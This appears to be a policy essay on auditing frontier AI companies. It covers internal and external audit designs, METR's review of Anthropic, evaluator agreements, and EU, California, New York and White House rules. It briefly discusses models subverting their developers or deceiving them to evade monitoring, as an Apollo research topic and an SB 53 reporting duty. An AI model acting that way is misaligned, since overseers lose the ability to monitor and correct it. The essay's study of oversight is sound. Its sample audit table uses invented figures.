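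Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three levels. Model-level audits test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. System-level audits cover the surrounding technology, such as access controls and monitoring. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, who can override them, and how warnings are passed upwards. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, and expect their results to stay valid longest because governance structures don't change often. That expectation looks optimistic for OpenAI, which changed who oversees its safety teams twice in 2026.

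To find out whether a warning changed anything, auditors also need more than organisation charts and policies. They have to read internal reports and incident records, interview staff, and sometimes examine test results and logs. Each extra person with technical access makes a leak more likely. A company can reduce this risk by giving auditors different levels of access or by letting them read the most sensitive files only in a secure room. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs, since an in-house team is more secure but may be less independent.

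### A sample audit

Suppose a board asks its auditors whether alignment findings reached the people who approved the company's last three major releases. The audit could go as follows:

1. Collect every serious finding from the researchers' own records. The launch files won't do, because they contain only the findings that got through.
2. Trace each finding forward to the release decision, noting when it arrived, who read it, and whether the summary was accurate.
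3. Work backwards from the launch files. If one states that the model rarely deceives users, ask for the tests behind that statement.
4. Interview researchers privately about problems they never wrote down.

The table shows invented results for 40 findings, divided by whether fixing the problem would have delayed the launch.

| Stage | No delay needed | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers recorded the finding | 30 | 10 |
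| It reached the decision-maker before release | 26 | 4 |
| The summary kept the main warning | 24 | 2 |
| The decision-maker replied in writing | 20 | 2 |
| The company changed something | 12 | 1 |

Of the 40 findings, 30 reached the decision-maker, but the rate was 87% for findings that were easy to act on and 40% for those that would have delayed a launch. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 1% of the time, so the auditors should look for whoever is filtering out the launch-delaying findings.

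The bottom row is harder to judge because leaders can have good reasons for accepting a small risk. Auditors shouldn't remake the release decision in hindsight, but they can establish whether someone with the authority to act saw an accurate account of the problem and gave a reason for the choice.

If a company has too many findings to trace them all, the auditors can trace a random sample, but a small sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if all 20 findings in a sample reached the decision-maker, up to about 14% of the rest might not have.

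Weak audit functions usually fail at follow-up. For each failure the auditors find, the board should name an executive to fix it and set a deadline. The auditors should then trace what happens to the findings from the next release, because a company can adopt a policy on escalating concerns without anyone following it. The head of audit should also send the board a list of overdue fixes that names the executives responsible.

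### Why internal audit could fail

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Gomez and colleagues add that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would cover about three releases, and some findings would concern a model the company had already replaced. A short review before each major release, with a deeper audit once a year, would deal with much of this problem.

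Finding auditors with the right expertise is harder. An auditor who doesn't understand an experiment on deceptive behaviour can still confirm that the report on it reached the chief executive. Judging whether the summary toned down the findings requires someone who understands the experiment, and most such people work in the teams under audit or for a rival. They may also own shares in the company, so the board would have to pay them in something other than shares.

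Nobody has tested any of this at a frontier AI company. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any existing checks, internal or external, cover these companies' governance as a whole, and their paper proposes a design without testing it. The experience of banks that appointed risk officers because the law required it suggests that a unit that exists only on paper would achieve little. Internal audit reports normally go no further than the board, so outsiders would learn nothing from even an excellent one unless the company published the results.

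### What a proper external audit would require

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party rigorously checking a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors look mainly at particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust, and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues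 say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

Questions about alignment research mostly require access to a company's internal records and staff. An auditor who can only test a model can't learn whether its developers ignored a warning about it. An auditor who can read governance records, check how the company allocates its compute and interview staff has a reasonable chance of finding out, though a company that set out to hide the warning might still succeed.

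The proposal lets companies correct factual errors in a draft, but not choose the tests or shape the conclusions. Conclusions would lapse when the conditions behind them change. For example, if an audit found that alignment staff could reach the board directly, the company shouldn't keep citing that finding after moving those staff to another department. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while directors, executives and in some cases regulators get the full version.

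### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for future fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standardising the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and imposing a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor in either direction. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. These measures reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

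A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these firms systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

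AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose their auditors. This would probably help less than it did in Gujarat, where anyone with the right equipment could repeat an auditor's measurement of a chimney's emissions. Few organisations can audit a frontier AI company, and two competent auditors might disagree about whether its managers took a finding seriously enough.

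### METR's review of Anthropic

The closest existing example is METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies have given it access to models and free usage. A company that disliked a report therefore couldn't withhold a fee, but it could refuse to let METR back in.

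From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It studied test scores for unreleased models, data on training, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models.

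METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's safety framework set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and the company planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic also put its central estimate just below two and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low,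 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two", which it thought understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

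This is good evidence that outside review can expose differences between what a company believes and what it publishes. Only someone with the private report could have noticed the missing sentence. Shortly before listing its shares, Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion less reassuring than its own.

METR's earlier work suggests that Anthropic doesn't punish criticism by reducing access. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Anthropic gave METR far more data for the next review.

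### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material, but beyond that readers have to trust its judgement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is plausible for training methods, but the same redactions would also protect the company from embarrassment, and readers can't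 tell the two motives apart. A regulator or a second auditor could read the full version and report whether the conclusions follow from it and whether the redactions were necessary.

The review contains little about how Anthropic treats its alignment researchers. METR studied the speed of capabilities research, which affects how much time alignment researchers have but not whether anyone listens to them. The abandoned check of the compute allocated to safety would have been more useful for judging that treatment. An audit of decisions should also need fewer redactions than this review, because knowing, for example, that four out of ten findings reached the chief executive before a launch wouldn't help a rival train a better model.

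METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, but on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, readers might never have known that the review existed.

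### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since promised closer scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

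Altman pledged similar access at OpenAI in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four will do some form of alignment work. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they tried. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. As written, this rule is better than the one METR worked under at Anthropic.

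Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would cause problems for an audit of structure, because conversations are often the only evidence that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The agreements are short, limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support the complaint about scope.

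Transluce's work may come closest to the sample audit. Its first assignment lasts six weeks and covers the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organisations plan a second, of about eight weeks, in early 2027, when Transluce would also get information on how test results inform release decisions. If Transluce can publish what it learns, outsiders may get their first independent account of whether the results affect those decisions.

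### What the rules make visible

The agreements with evaluators are voluntary, and a company can end them. The table compares what outsiders would learn about a company's support for alignment research under four sets of rules.

| Rules | What the public sees | What regulators or directors see | What nobody has to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At most a summary of the safety framework and model reports | Who is responsible for managing, monitoring and checking risk | Alignment research's share of compute |
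| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Serious incidents, risks from internal use, staff reports | Who manages the researchers, and how often leaders overrule them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | The same as in California |
| White House accord | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, which go to a board committee | Anything outside the scope that the company and its auditor agree |

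### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers company structure in the most detail. It is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

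Under the Code's eighth commitment, a company must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking severe risks. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development, and a head of internal audit or a similar person checks the whole process. In July, OpenAI made one vice president responsible for both research and safety, which would not meet the first of these conditions if that person also monitors risk. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to somebody else, and an assessor should ask who has it.

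The same commitment requires the board to make sure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum and covers risk management in general, so a company could comply while giving long-term alignment research very little. The Code gives more specific examples of a healthy risk culture: staff can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

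All this would be useful evidence if outsiders could see it, but companies send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office and have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can ask for more, and the public mostly has to rely on it to do so.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that built a state-of-the-art model with less computation could avoid these requirements.

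Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it and how the company manages the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. This makes process indicators easier to find, but the law doesn't prescribe any particular practice, so a company could comply by describing a safety committee that its chief executive is free to ignore. When a company releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to hire any.

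SB 53 requires companies to report some alignment failures. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The duty doesn't apply if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it, so deception that researchers discover this way might never be reported.

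The law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. That should include many alignment researchers, though someone who studies the inner workings of small models might have trouble proving they qualify. Large companies must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A researcher whose manager suppressed a finding has a legal route to the board, but the board could easily receive the report after the model has launched.

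The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and companies that redact their published documents must explain why and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a public case by the attorney general is probably the greater deterrent.

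New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it adds little new information about companies' structure. But it shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. A specialised regulator could learn to ask better questions than a general one. The act has no whistleblower section.

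### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the text. Under its four commitments, each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to make sure this monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee receive reports from the internal team and the outside assessor.

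On paper, the accord is close to the combination of internal and external audit that Schuett and Brundage et al. recommend, and it covers Meta and xAI, the companies whose internal checks outsiders know least about. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of its four commitments requires a company to publish anything. The commitments also concern whether controls on models work, so an auditor could confirm that every monitor was running properly without asking whether the company acts on its alignment research.

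According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled which standards the auditors should apply.

A company can meet the December deadline by renaming an existing team. The accord does not require companies to answer an assessor's questions, but from January an assessor can ask each of the six who leads its internal team, who sets that person's pay, whether the team may examine release decisions as well as monitoring software, and whether the outside auditor can publish without permission.
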